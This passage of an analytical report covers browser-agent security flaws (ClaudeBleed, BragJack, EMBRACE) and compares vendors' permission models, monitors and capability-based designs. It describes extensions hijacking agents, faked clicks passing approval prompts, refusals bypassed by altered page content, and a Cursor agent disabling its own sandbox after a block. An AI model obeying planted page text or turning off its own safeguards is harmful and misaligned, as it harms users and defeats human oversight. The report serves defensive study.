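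Retiring Dispatch may not remove the problem. Januschewsky (2026), in *Claude Dispatch migrieren*, names Remote Control, a Claude Code feature, as its replacement for programming tasks. Weizman says Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack, since both are designed to let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. He infers this from their architecture and hasn't published a test of either. The inference is plausible, but a product with the same architecture could still ask for approval somewhere an extension can't reach.

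### ClaudeBleed and BragJack

Claude's browser extension had a similar flaw in how it checked senders. In April 2026, LayerX found that it accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking which program had put the script there. Another extension could therefore control Claude even with no special permissions. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* calls the flaw ClaudeBleed and attributes it to loose permissions combined with trust in a command's origin.

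LayerX used the flaw to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send email as the user and take source code from a private GitHub repository. The other extension lacked permission to do any of this, but Claude had it, and LayerX describes Claude as a confused deputy. The case closely fits Hardy's analysis, because Claude used the authority of the user's sessions to carry out another program's commands.

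Claude refused some actions, including sharing a company's Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got around such refusals by changing what Claude saw on the page so that a dangerous action looked harmless. A model's judgment is a weak safeguard when the attacker controls both the request and the page the model uses to check it.

LayerX reported ClaudeBleed on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about the problem and that an upcoming release would remove the faulty part of the extension. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, added approval prompts for sensitive actions but kept the faulty part. LayerX found ways around the prompts and calls the fix partial.

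BragJack, also by Forever Security, extends the problem to assistants built into browsers. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), each assistant has a browser component that can, for example, read the screen or act on pages, and that accepts commands only from one trusted website. Because extensions can change websites, Forever Security's extension was able to take over the trusted site and send its own commands. The attack required the extension to be installed already, with two common permissions.

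The researchers tested five products. The extension could direct the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Chrome, it couldn't direct an agent, but it could read files on the computer and turn on the camera and microphone. Comet was the worst case because the extension could also read files there. The researchers know of no real attacks.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, rated 4.2, on 2 July. The findings on the other three products aren't listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and come from Forever Security's own account, though it says all five vendors paid it a bounty. The bounty amounts aren't a good guide to severity. Forever Security lists the same main capability, control of the agent, for Edge and Claude in Chrome, but received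 $5,000 for one and $600 for the other.

### Clicks that no person made

Products often ask for a click before a sensitive action, on the assumption that a click comes from a person. *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, July 2026) reported that the security company Manifold Security had found a way around this safeguard in Claude's extension. The extension accepted clicks generated by a script as the user's own. An attacker could use them to start Claude on tasks involving Gmail, calendars and other private data. Manifold said it had alerted Anthropic several times.

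Re-authentication by email failed in Zenity's test because the agent could read the mailbox. Approval buttons fail in the same way when the program asking for permission can also press the button. Anthropic's May update to its extension partly addressed this by putting the new prompts in Claude's side panel, which scripts from other extensions can't operate. But the extension also has a mode in which Claude acts without asking, and LayerX could still use the flaw when the user had chosen that mode. LayerX also found that an attacker could turn the prompts off by starting a session in which Claude acted without asking, even if the user had chosen to be asked.

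LayerX also found that Claude's confirmations weren't tied to particular actions, so a general "yes" could satisfy a request for a specific approval. It recommends that each approval cover one named action and work only once. This would stop an attacker from reusing an approval, but not from pressing the approval button to grant a new one, so the button also has to be somewhere the attacker can't reach.

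It also recommends that the website prove its identity to the extension with a signed request. That probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because a malicious script inside claude.ai could use whatever the page uses to sign requests, which is the problem Parecki and colleagues describe for web applications. Accepting messages only from named extensions, which LayerX also suggests, is stronger because the sender's identity no longer depends on what is running inside a web page.

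The phone could provide the missing evidence for commands from another device. If the agent accepted approvals only on the paired phone, a browser extension couldn't give them. Users would have to pick up the phone more often, and many would no doubt approve requests without reading them, but an attacker would have to deceive a person instead of running a script.

In the meantime, Forever Security advises users to turn off cross-device control if they don't need it and to treat extensions with the same care as other software. A developer can also sign in to claude.ai in a browser profile with no extensions, which removes the main precondition for these attacks.

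### Built-in browsers with looser rules

A developer who uses the browser inside a coding tool avoids most of the extensions in their everyday profile. But an ordinary browser also protects the computer from web pages, and some built-in browsers have weakened that protection. Forever Security published five examples on 29 October 2026 under the name EMBRACE. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, describes three rules that ordinary browsers enforce:

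- a web page can't run commands on the computer;
- a local file open in the browser can't read the user's other files;
- only the browser can write the address in the address bar.

Vendors had relaxed the rules in their built-in browsers so that an agent could preview a project or read an open tab. One of those rules failed in each of the five coding tools. *EMBRACE Flaws in 5 AI Coding Tools Enable Code Execution* (Ahmed, 2026) lists the results as code execution, file theft and a falsified address bar.

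The code execution happened in Cursor. A web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button and gave the agent a command the developer couldn't see. The agent asked for approval, which took one press of Enter. This was partly a prompt injection, since the agent took the command from the page, and partly clickjacking, since the developer approved something other than what the page appeared to offer. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. Anthropic saw the same tendency to work around restrictions in its own models. When an agent can turn off its sandbox, the sandbox's reliability depends on the agent and the person approving its requests.

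In GitHub Copilot, a page could display a false address. This is less damaging than running a command, but developers rely on the address to decide whether to sign in or approve something.

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local file from a prepared project could read the rest of the disk once the developer opened it. In Forever Security's test, the file collected server keys and access tokens and sent them out. Claude Desktop and VS Code had an incomplete check to limit such files to their project folder, and Codex had no check.

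The flaw in Codex's browser matters more because it got around Codex's sandbox, which by default lets a hostile command find a key but not send it away. A file opened in that browser could find a key and send it. A developer who kept the agent's shell offline for safety would still have been exposed after opening one page.

### The dispute over Workspace Trust

Many coding tools ask developers whether they trust a project folder when they open it. Microsoft calls this Workspace Trust. Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever Security's reports on the file-reading flaw because the developer had already accepted that prompt. Weizman told Zorz that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because refusing makes a project unusable in an AI tool, and that the prompt offers "zero protection to the user".

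The vendors have a good case. A hostile project can do harm without a browser flaw, because its build scripts and tests may run with the developer's own access, and its author can put code that steals files in any of them. If the developer has told the tool to trust that project, fixing the preview doesn't remove those risks. Vendors also can't inspect every project, so they have to rely on the developer's decision. If they treated every accepted prompt as meaningless, they couldn't let developers run downloaded code.

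One argument for Weizman's view is that developers see the prompt when they open the project, before they have had much chance to examine it, and can't do the work they opened it for if they refuse. "Everyone" is an exaggeration, and he gives no figures, but in Anthropic's own study only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Developers may also think they are agreeing to let the agent edit and test the project. Few would expect that opening a report in it could expose the keys to their servers.

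The main question is whether the flaw gives a trusted project more access than trust was meant to give it. Claude Desktop and VS Code already limited a local page to its project folder, which would be pointless if trusting a folder let its pages read the whole disk. A page that got past this limit therefore broke the vendors' own rule. The comparison with build scripts also fails where a sandbox keeps those scripts off the internet. It works better for a tool that runs a trusted project's scripts without a sandbox, because a hostile project's author could then steal the files anyway.

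Anthropic declined Forever Security's report of 23 July but accepted as valid a report that Noma Security filed the next day. If both reports described the same flaw, as Zorz's account suggests, Anthropic didn't consistently treat trusting the folder as a reason to reject a report.

Weizman seems to me right about these particular flaws, though his argument doesn't show that trust prompts are useless.

 

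Approving a prompt about a folder can reasonably count as consent to run the project's code, but not to a failure in the tool's own limits, which the developer had no way of knowing about.

### Which flaws vendors had fixed by December 2026

The table groups the cases by the main fault. ThisBash also involved unverified clicks, because the extension could approve its own requests.

| Case | What the attacker needed | Boundary crossed | Reported to vendor | Last reported status |
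|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unverified sender** | | | | |
| ThisBash (Claude Dispatch) | An extension that can run scripts on claude.ai, and Dispatch turned on | Website to commands on the computer | 14 May 2026 | Not fixed; shutdown in stages from 7 December |
| ClaudeBleed (Claude in Chrome) | Any installed extension | One extension to another extension's powers | 27 April 2026 | Partial fix on 6 May |
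| BragJack (five products) | An extension with two common permissions | Extension to the built-in assistant | Before the fixes | Chrome fixed in January, Edge on 2 July; no public fix listed for the others |
| **Unverified click** | | | | |
| Simulated clicks (Claude in Chrome) | A script that can generate clicks | Script to actions that need a user's click | Several times, according to Manifold | Open on 19 July |
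| **Looser browser** | | | | |
| EMBRACE: Cursor | A visit to a page and one keypress | Website to commands on the computer | Before publication | Fixed by 29 October |
| EMBRACE: Copilot | A visit to a page | Website to the address bar | Before publication | Fixed by 29 October |
| EMBRACE: Claude Desktop | A file opened from a trusted project | Local file to the rest of the disk | 23 July 2026 | Not among the flaws still open on 29 October |
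| EMBRACE: VS Code | A file opened from a trusted project | Local file to the rest of the disk | Before publication | Open on 29 October |
| EMBRACE: Codex | A file opened from a prepared project | Local file to the rest of the disk | 27 July 2026 | Open on 29 October |

Dispatch is the clearest case of a flaw still open in early December, since Anthropic hadn't yet begun to switch it off. OpenAI hadn't replied to Forever Security's report on Codex by the end of October. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning about Codex and VS Code that "Anyone using either tool is still exposed." The reports on Claude's extension are older, and LayerX's account stops at version 1.0.70, so it doesn't show how later versions behave.

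Several of the companies that found these flaws profit from concern about them. KIberblick notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that the company's EMBRACE report is therefore also advertising, but KIberblick considers the technical details well documented. LayerX sells browser protection to companies, according to Ynetnews' *Browser war 3.0*. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published the original Chrome case behind BragJack and recommended the company's own secure browser in the same article.

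The vendors' responses are good evidence that most of the flaws were real. Google and Microsoft released fixes. Anthropic accepted the ThisBash report as valid and said that an earlier report already covered ClaudeBleed. The finders' commercial interest gives more reason to doubt their claims about scale than the existence of the flaws. Forever Security describes ThisBash as a way to infiltrate organizations, but it demonstrated only a calculator opening on one computer. How often an attacker could do more depends on how many people have both a compromised extension and an agent that accepts commands from the same browser, and none of the finders has measured that.

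## Vendor permission models compared

When a vendor fixes a flaw like those in Claude's extension or Codex's browser, the product goes back to following its own permission rules. Those rules determine what an agent may do when everything works as designed, and they differ a good deal between products. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Which browser profile does the agent use?
2. What does one approval cover: a site, an action, a tool or a whole session?
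3. What enforces the rule: the model, the harness, the browser or the service?
4. Which actions need the user's confirmation?
5. Do the rules for shell commands depend on what the agent has read in the browser?

The last question arises only for agents with combined privileges, and vendors' documentation covers it least. A product can have careful rules for both its browser and its shell and still have nothing that stops text on a web page from leading the agent to run a command.

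### What one approval covers

Suppose the developer with the broken tooltip, whose everyday Chrome profile is signed in to 12 sites, tries five products in turn.

With Chrome DevTools for agents, the agent starts in a separate profile and gets no further than the login page. The developer can sign in there or switch to auto-connect, which attaches the agent to the everyday profile. Chrome then shows a dialog, and one click on "Allow" gives the agent access to all 12 sites until it disconnects. Google provides narrower settings, but they are off by default. One limits the agent to a list of web addresses, and another stops it from running scripts in pages. A list containing only the dashboard would, in theory, reduce the agent's 156 paths between contexts to the two the task needs. The developer would probably have to extend the list if the dashboard loads its charts from another address.

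Codex asks the developer for permission before using each website host. The developer can approve the dashboard's host for the current chat or permanently, and Codex asks again before it uses any of the other 11 sites. The same rule applies in Codex's built-in browser and through its Chrome extension. Because approval applies to the whole host, approving a code-hosting site covers both the developer's private repositories and every stranger's comment. OpenAI also offers a setting that turns off these requests for all sites, and its documentation marks that setting as an elevated risk.

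GitHub Copilot in the code editor VS Code handles permission by browser tab. GitHub (2026) made browser tools available to all users in July and turned them on by default. Pages the agent opens run in a temporary session with no logins. To show it the dashboard, the developer opens the page in VS Code's own browser, signs in, and selects "Share with Agent", which they can undo at any time. The browser tools cannot reach the developer's everyday logins, which stay in Chrome. According to Microsoft's *Use browser tools with agents*, sharing a tab gives the agent the tab's cookies and storage as well as the visible page.

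Cursor asks for approval before each browser action by default. This is the smallest unit of approval among the five models, and it produces the most prompts, since finding out why a tooltip doesn't appear could take dozens of actions. Companies can add a list of allowed origins, which Cursor calls best-effort protection. The agent can't open an unlisted site directly, but a link, redirect or script on an allowed site can still take the browser there. Cursor then blocks the agent's tools on that page, so the agent can't click or type.

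Claude Code's rules depend most on the mode. A developer first has to connect it to Chrome. A repository's settings file can't do this, which Anthropic says is meant to prevent a downloaded project from connecting Claude to someone's browser. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before browser actions and offers to allow all actions on the current site for the session.

Interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now normally start in auto mode, where a second model, called the classifier, screens actions. When the classifier approves an action on a site, the extension skips its own check of whether the developer has allowed that site, unless the developer has written a rule that denies Claude access to at least one site. Without such a rule, the agent may work on a site that the developer never approved. Claude Code is stricter in VS Code when the browser connects automatically at the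 start of a session. It then asks about each site the developer hasn't allowed, even in the mode that skips most other prompts, until the developer types "@browser".

Some actions need a separate confirmation. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three that Claude asks about even on sites the user always allows: downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information and granting authorizations. If Claude follows the rule on authorizations, it would stop at a consent page like the one in Hossen's tests. Codex asks every time before reading the browsing history and offers no permanent approval. VS Code never automatically grants a page access to the camera, microphone or location, and its agents can't approve such requests for the user.

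Anthropic recommends a more limited use of the extension than its permission rules allow. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate profile without sensitive accounts and strongly advises against using the extension for work accounts that hold sensitive company data. The staging dashboard could easily be one of those accounts, in which case the warning covers one of the more obvious uses of a feature that Anthropic advertises for signed-in apps.

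None of the five products asks the service to enforce anything.

### Whether the shell's rules depend on what the browser read

Suppose a comment on the dashboard recommends a package that supposedly fixes tooltips, and the agent decides to install it. None of the five products seems to have a rule, enforced by code, that tightens the shell's permissions once the agent has read a web page. Claude Code and Codex do have reviewing models that may detect where a command came from, though they use different evidence.

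Anthropic says that Claude Code's classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or appear to result from hostile content. Anthropic's server now reviews actions in many sessions. When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier itself, it includes the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions, but not the results of those actions. Text on a web page therefore can't influence the classifier directly. The classifier doesn't receive the dashboard's recommendation of the package either, so it has to judge whether the command fits what the developer asked for. A separate probe scans incoming content and warns the agent about text that looks like an injection. If the probe misses the comment, the only remaining sign of the attack is the mismatch between the command and the request.

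Codex has an optional setting in which another agent reviews its approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this reviewer usually sees the outputs of earlier tool calls, so it may well see that a request came from a comment, but it also reads the attacker's text. In its own testing, OpenAI found that attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer sees only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so if the agent changes a build script inside the project because of something on a page, nobody reviews the change before it happens.

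In Cursor, terminal commands need approval by default. The optional Auto-review mode immediately runs commands on the developer's allowlist, runs others in a sandbox if they can work there, and sends the rest to a classifier. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* says that the classifier receives the current request and any custom instructions from the user.

Copilot is losing a separate approval step for web page content that is meant to help against prompt injection. In the older "Local" version, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, VS Code asks once before contacting a web address and again before adding the page's content to the prompt. The current version's built-in tool for fetching web pages asks only about contacting the address, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. Developers probably approved many pages without reading them, but the second prompt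 at least let them decide whether to add the content. Copilot's sandbox, when a developer turns it on, allows outgoing internet access by default, whereas Codex's sandbox doesn't.

Chrome DevTools for agents supplies browser tools to whichever coding agent the developer uses. That agent's harness, not Chrome DevTools, controls which shell commands run.

A few rules work in the opposite direction, from the computer to the browser. Claude Code can upload a file to a website only if the session's rules let it read that file, and it refuses to upload files whose names or folders suggest credentials. These checks cover uploads, but an agent can also type what it has read into a form. VS Code lets administrators set one list of permitted domains for both the agent's tools and the built-in browser. This keeps the browser from reaching sites that an offline shell can't, but the list is off by default.

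### Google's design for Gemini in Chrome

Google has published a fuller account of the rules for its browser agent than any of these vendors has for a coding agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Chrome should limit Gemini when it acts in a signed-in browser. The main limit, Agent Origin Sets, restricts which sites the agent can carry information between.

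For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into read-only and read-writable sets. Gemini can read pages from both sets but can act only on pages from read-writable origins. Chrome doesn't show Gemini an embedded page, such as an ad, if its origin is in neither set. The gating function doesn't see web content, so a page's text can't get its origin added to either set.

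The effect is easy to calculate. If a task has r read-only origins and w read-writable ones, the agent can carry information from any of the r + w origins to any of the w writable ones. Leaving out paths from an origin to itself, the number of paths between sites is

w(r + w − 1).

In Parker's example, an agent collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. If the recipe site is read-only and the shop is writable, the formula gives one path, from the recipe site to the shop. It gives 132 paths for an agent that can read and write on all 12 of the developer's sites.

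The sets can change during the task. When Gemini tries to open a new origin, a model checks whether it is relevant before Chrome adds it, and the same check applies when a page moves to a new origin by itself. A model could leak private data just by opening a page whose address contains it, so Chrome restricts addresses that the model writes to ones that are already known and public.

Google first built a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable set. Parker's description allows two interpretations. If Gemini could read any site but act only on those in the set, an attacker could still move data from the other 11 sites into the shop, leaving 11 paths. If Gemini could use only sites in the set, the recipe site would also have to be in it and would become writable, leaving two paths, and both counts are far lower than 132. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026 found that Gemini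 could read embedded pages from other origins, which suggests that Google hadn't yet added the limit on reading.

Origin Sets also do not separate one part of a site from another, so they do not address attacks that stay inside one site, like the one Trail of Bits demonstrated on Instagram. Such attacks create no new path between origins.

The User Alignment Critic is meant to catch some of those attacks. It is a separate Gemini model that checks each action the main model proposes before Chrome carries it out. It receives information about the action, such as what the agent would click, but no unfiltered page content, so planted text can't reach it directly. It judges only whether the action serves the user's goal, and vetoes the action if it doesn't. The main model then gets feedback and makes a new plan, or returns control to the user after repeated failures.

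Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the main model but argues that its job is simpler. The missing context could still matter when an action fits the user's goal but its details came from a page. In Hossen's webhook test, for example, the user had asked for the setup without naming an address, so a critic might have seen no reason to object.

Chrome also asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. The agent "will try to pause" and ask before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. This wording is weaker, presumably because the agent or a classifier has to recognize that an action is consequential.

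A developer who connects Claude Code or Codex to Chrome largely bypasses these boundaries, which Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for breaking. The gating function and the critic check plans made by Gemini's own model. A separate coding agent plans in its own harness, and Google's auto-connect instructions don't mention origin sets, a critic or purchase confirmations. The same developer could therefore have Gemini order groceries under a strict list of origins, then give a coding agent access to everything just to look at a chart.

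Parker mentions that when Gemini uses tools that aren't web pages, Google sorts the calls into reads and writes and checks that they are appropriate. A harness could do the same for shell commands, although it is often hard to tell in advance what a command will write.

### What a person can judge from a prompt

Most of the five products ask the user when their rules don't determine whether an action is allowed. An approval prompt is useful only if it contains the information the user needs to decide.

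Microsoft advises developers to compare the actual command, path, web address or account with the task, and not to rely only on the agent's explanation. In the tooltip task, this works well if Codex asks to use the company's webmail, because a chart doesn't require email. A prompt about the code-hosting site is harder to judge. The agent may have a good reason to go there, and the prompt shows only the host, not which repository the agent will open or what it will post.

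A prompt about an action has more detail but usually leaves out the reason for the action. The command to install a package looks the same whether the project's documentation or a stranger's comment recommended it. With combined privileges, the source of the recommendation is often the most important fact, and the developer has to decide without it. A developer could find it by scrolling back through the agent's steps, but few people would do that a dozen times an hour.

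The scope of an approval can also be hard to see. Copilot lets a developer approve a suggested command prefix, such as "npm run build", for the rest of the session or permanently. That approval covers any arguments that follow, and the name of a build script doesn't show what the script does. In the Cursor forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that one approval prompt had a pre-ticked box that switched the whole product to Auto-review mode. Cursor agreed that this wasn't clear enough as consent.

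### Approval fatigue and automatic review

Prompts also come too often. In March 2026, Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried VS Code's default approvals and counted nine stops in one early test and 13 in another. People who have to approve too many prompts stop reading them, which vendors call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees, and that rate isn't taken as evidence of careless review.

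The study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because everyone in it saw a command that they should have refused. Anthropic reports that 13.6% refused it, and that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed more than four out of five dangerous commands. Asking less often therefore wouldn't by itself make them good reviewers.

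Auto mode, given the same 1,053 commands, blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Real developers might do better than these testers, who worked in a prepared environment with no code of their own to lose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and may have assumed that speed counted. Anthropic also ran the study to support a decision about its own product. On the other hand, the planted command was clearly dangerous, and commands from a well-written injection would usually look more ordinary.

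Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and the people who had chosen auto mode may have been doing different work.

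People also find ways to avoid prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. They argue that frequent prompts make people less safe, because people who tire of them either turn off the limits or approve requests they don't understand.

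In an illustration of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. A person is much more likely to read three questions than 720.

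The vendors also have commercial reasons. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and OpenAI says that a group of agents can't stop every few minutes to ask for permission. These motives don't make the safety argument wrong, but they would have pushed the vendors in the same direction even if the evidence had been weaker.

Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In tests with synthetic cases, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving untrusted code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. The rate was 90.2% when OpenAI included other kinds, such as deletions, though OpenAI considers many of the missed cases minor. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, attacked Anthropic's classifier, which still missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it after improvements.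 Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and wouldn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Most of this evidence also concerns shell commands. The prompt-injection tests behind Anthropic's 720 failed attempts included browser tasks, but they used a browser connection the testers had built, not the vendors' own extensions. Nobody has published a comparison of how well people and classifiers judge clicks in signed-in websites, where a harmful action may be a polite message to the wrong person. A developer would probably recognize that mistake more easily than a dangerous shell command, because it involves people they know.

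There is a hint of this in Anthropic's figures, where users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect disagreements about programming rather than concerns about danger. But a plan covers things the developer understands and has opinions on, such as which parts of a system to change. This doesn't always help, as when the user in Zenity's test approved a reasonable-looking plan.

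In Autopilot mode, where the agent works without stopping, VS Code refuses any request to share one of the user's tabs, without consulting a person or a classifier. If the agent needs a signed-in page while the developer is away, it has to work without that page.

### Rules in code and rules for the model

A rule can be code that blocks an action, a judgment by a second model, or an instruction that the agent's own model has learned or read. All three look alike on a settings page or in a help article, but they fail in different ways. An attacker who controls what the agent reads can influence the third kind most directly.

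Anthropic's guide to its extension lists actions that Claude may not take regardless of permissions, including "Completing instructions from emails or web content". No code can reliably enforce this rule, because it would have to tell such instructions apart from the user's every time, which would solve prompt injection. Claude broke the rule in Zenity's test. The guide also says that Claude needs explicit permission to grant authorizations in every mode, but it describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions automatically. If both statements are accurate, the rule about authorizations in that mode depends on Claude's training.

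Claude Code's documentation is clearer about the difference between instructions and enforced rules. If a developer writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier treats it as a reason to block pushes. But the classifier rereads the conversation to find that instruction, which can be lost when a long session is summarized to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells developers to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies in every mode. Microsoft's security guide makes the same distinction: "Instructions guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary."

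The firmest rules in the five products are enforced by code and mostly limit what the agent can reach. Chrome DevTools for agents gives the agent a separate profile, and VS Code gives it a tab without logins. A program can't attach to the everyday profile without going through Chrome's dialog, Codex's commands run offline, and a repository can't connect Claude to the browser. Planted text can't change these rules, but the code can contain mistakes, as the flaws found by Forever Security show.

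A rule in code can still be weak if it checks the wrong thing. VS Code decides which terminal commands to run automatically by analyzing their text, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls this "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" because the analysis can misread a command. Cursor's *Agent Security* likewise describes its run modes as best-effort guardrails. Claude Code checks uploads by file name, so it misses a password saved in an ordinary text file.

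The reviewing models are somewhere in between. Claude Code's classifier, Codex's Auto-review, Cursor's classifier, Copilot's "Assisted permissions" and Google's critic can judge whether an action fits a request, which ordinary code can hardly do. But they can make mistakes, and an attacker can try repeatedly. They are most useful when they supplement a limit enforced in code, as in Codex, where the reviewer considers only actions that the sandbox has already stopped. In Claude Code's default mode, the classifier has a larger role in browser actions because its approval replaces the extension's check of the site.

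VS Code can run the Claude, Codex and Copilot harnesses, but the Claude and Codex harnesses can't enforce Copilot's company-wide rules. Microsoft therefore turns those two off when such rules apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

### The five products in December 2026

The table lists the rules in vendors' documentation as of 5 December 2026, for default settings unless noted otherwise. It omits rules that depend only on the agent's own model.

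| Product | Browser profile | What one approval covers | What enforces it | What needs confirmation | Do shell rules depend on pages the agent has read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude in Chrome | Everyday profile, once the developer connects it | One action in auto mode; an action or a site in Manual mode | Harness and extension, with a classifier in auto mode | In auto mode, actions after repeated blocks; in Manual mode, most actions | Partly. A probe scans pages, and the classifier compares commands with the request |
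| OpenAI Codex | Its own profile in the built-in browser; everyday profile through the extension | One website host, for a chat or permanently | Harness; the operating system for the shell sandbox | Each new host, and every use of browsing history | Only with optional Auto-review, and only for requests to leave the sandbox |
| Chrome DevTools for agents | Separate profile; everyday profile with auto-connect | The whole browser until the agent disconnects | Chrome for the connection; the tool server for optional address lists | Each auto-connect connection | No. The coding agent's harness sets the shell's rules |
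| Cursor | Its own profile for each workspace | One browser action | Harness | Each browser action and terminal command | No documented rule. Optional Auto-review compares commands with the request |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Temporary session; the user's own tab if shared | One tab, until the user revokes it | VS Code, as both harness and browser | Sharing a tab, and tool calls that the user's settings don't already approve | No documented rule. Optional Assisted permissions has a model judge each call |

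## Research designs that separate authority

None of the five products has a rule in code that tightens the shell's permissions after the agent reads a web page. Several research groups have built systems with rules of this kind, or with limits on what each part of an agent can do. Much of this work starts from two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975.

### Least privilege and separation of privilege

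Least privilege, the rule of giving a program only the access its job requires, is hard to apply to a coding agent because the agent's job changes with every request. The agent uses the developer's same user account and browser profile whether it is fixing a tooltip or updating a dependency. To follow the rule, the harness has to determine what access each task, and preferably each step, needs before the agent starts reading untrusted text.

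Separation of privilege is the rule that a sensitive action should require two keys, held by different parties. Hegelich and colleagues argue that an agent loses this separation when a single session can read secrets, run shell commands and open network connections. For an agent with combined privileges, the rule would mean that text on a web page can't lead to a harmful command unless a second party, which the page can't influence, approves it. In the ThisBash attack, one party held both keys because the extension both sent the command and approved it.

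*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three coding agents separate privilege. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and identified the smallest group of participants that could bring about each one. In Codex's two modes with approvals, 597 of the outcomes were possible. The agent could bring about 318 of them alone, and the other 279 also needed the user or a reviewing model. In Full Access mode the agent could bring about all 599 alone, so that mode adds only two outcomes but removes the need for a second participant in 279.

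Starting more agents doesn't separate privilege by itself. Chen and colleagues found that a sub-agent in Codex has as much authority as the agent that started it, which gives an attacker another target with the same access. Restricting one tool may not help either. The planning mode of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, blocks the main agent's file-editing tool but not its shell, and the agent can still bring about the same 537 outcomes on its own. Similarly, the shell in Google's Antigravity opened a file that its file tools had blocked.

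The measure counts how many participants an outcome needs, not how carefully they check, so a user who approves nearly everything still counts fully as a second participant.

### Capabilities

Each of Hardy's capabilities names an object and grants a specific right to it, so a user who wanted debugging output in a certain file would give the compiler a capability for that file. A user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them, so the compiler could never overwrite them on that user's behalf.

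Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, adapt this idea to coding agents in a system called CapScope. They define a capability as a pair

c = (e, φ),

where e is a kind of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test that the arguments of a request either pass or fail. The capability covers a tool call if the tool has effect e and the call's arguments pass φ. For example, a capability with e = write and a φ that accepts any path in the source folder covers an edit to the chart code, but not an edit to a deployment script.

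CapScope's capabilities are weaker than Hardy's in one respect. The model still writes an ordinary file name, and the harness looks for a matching capability in a store that the model can't read or change. An attacker can therefore still name the target in planted text, and the call goes through if the agent holds a capability that covers it. An agent under CapScope can still be a confused deputy, but only within the capabilities it has been given.

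CapScope issues and checks those rights in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any file, the harness sends a separate model the developer's request and the names of the project's files. That model predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling, which is the most that any agent may do during the task. Nothing the agents read later can raise it, although a user can approve an extra right.
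3. When the main agent gives a subtask to a sub-agent, it proposes some rights to go with it. The harness drops any that exceed the ceiling.
4. The harness checks every tool call against the rights of the agent that made it, and refuses the call if none covers it.

If D is the ceiling and C′ is the set of proposed rights, the sub-agent receives

{c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D},

where c′ ⪯ c means that c′ has the same effect as c and accepts nothing that c rejects.

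The benefit comes from step 3. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a failing login test, and an attacker has tampered with the test so that its output contains an instruction to replace a signing key with one the attacker knows. The key is in an ordinary source file, which no list of forbidden files would include. The task requires permission to edit source files, so a policy for the whole task has to allow the edit. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that runs the tests and reads their output can't write source files, and the sub-agent that can write them hasn't read the output.

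### The 300 runs

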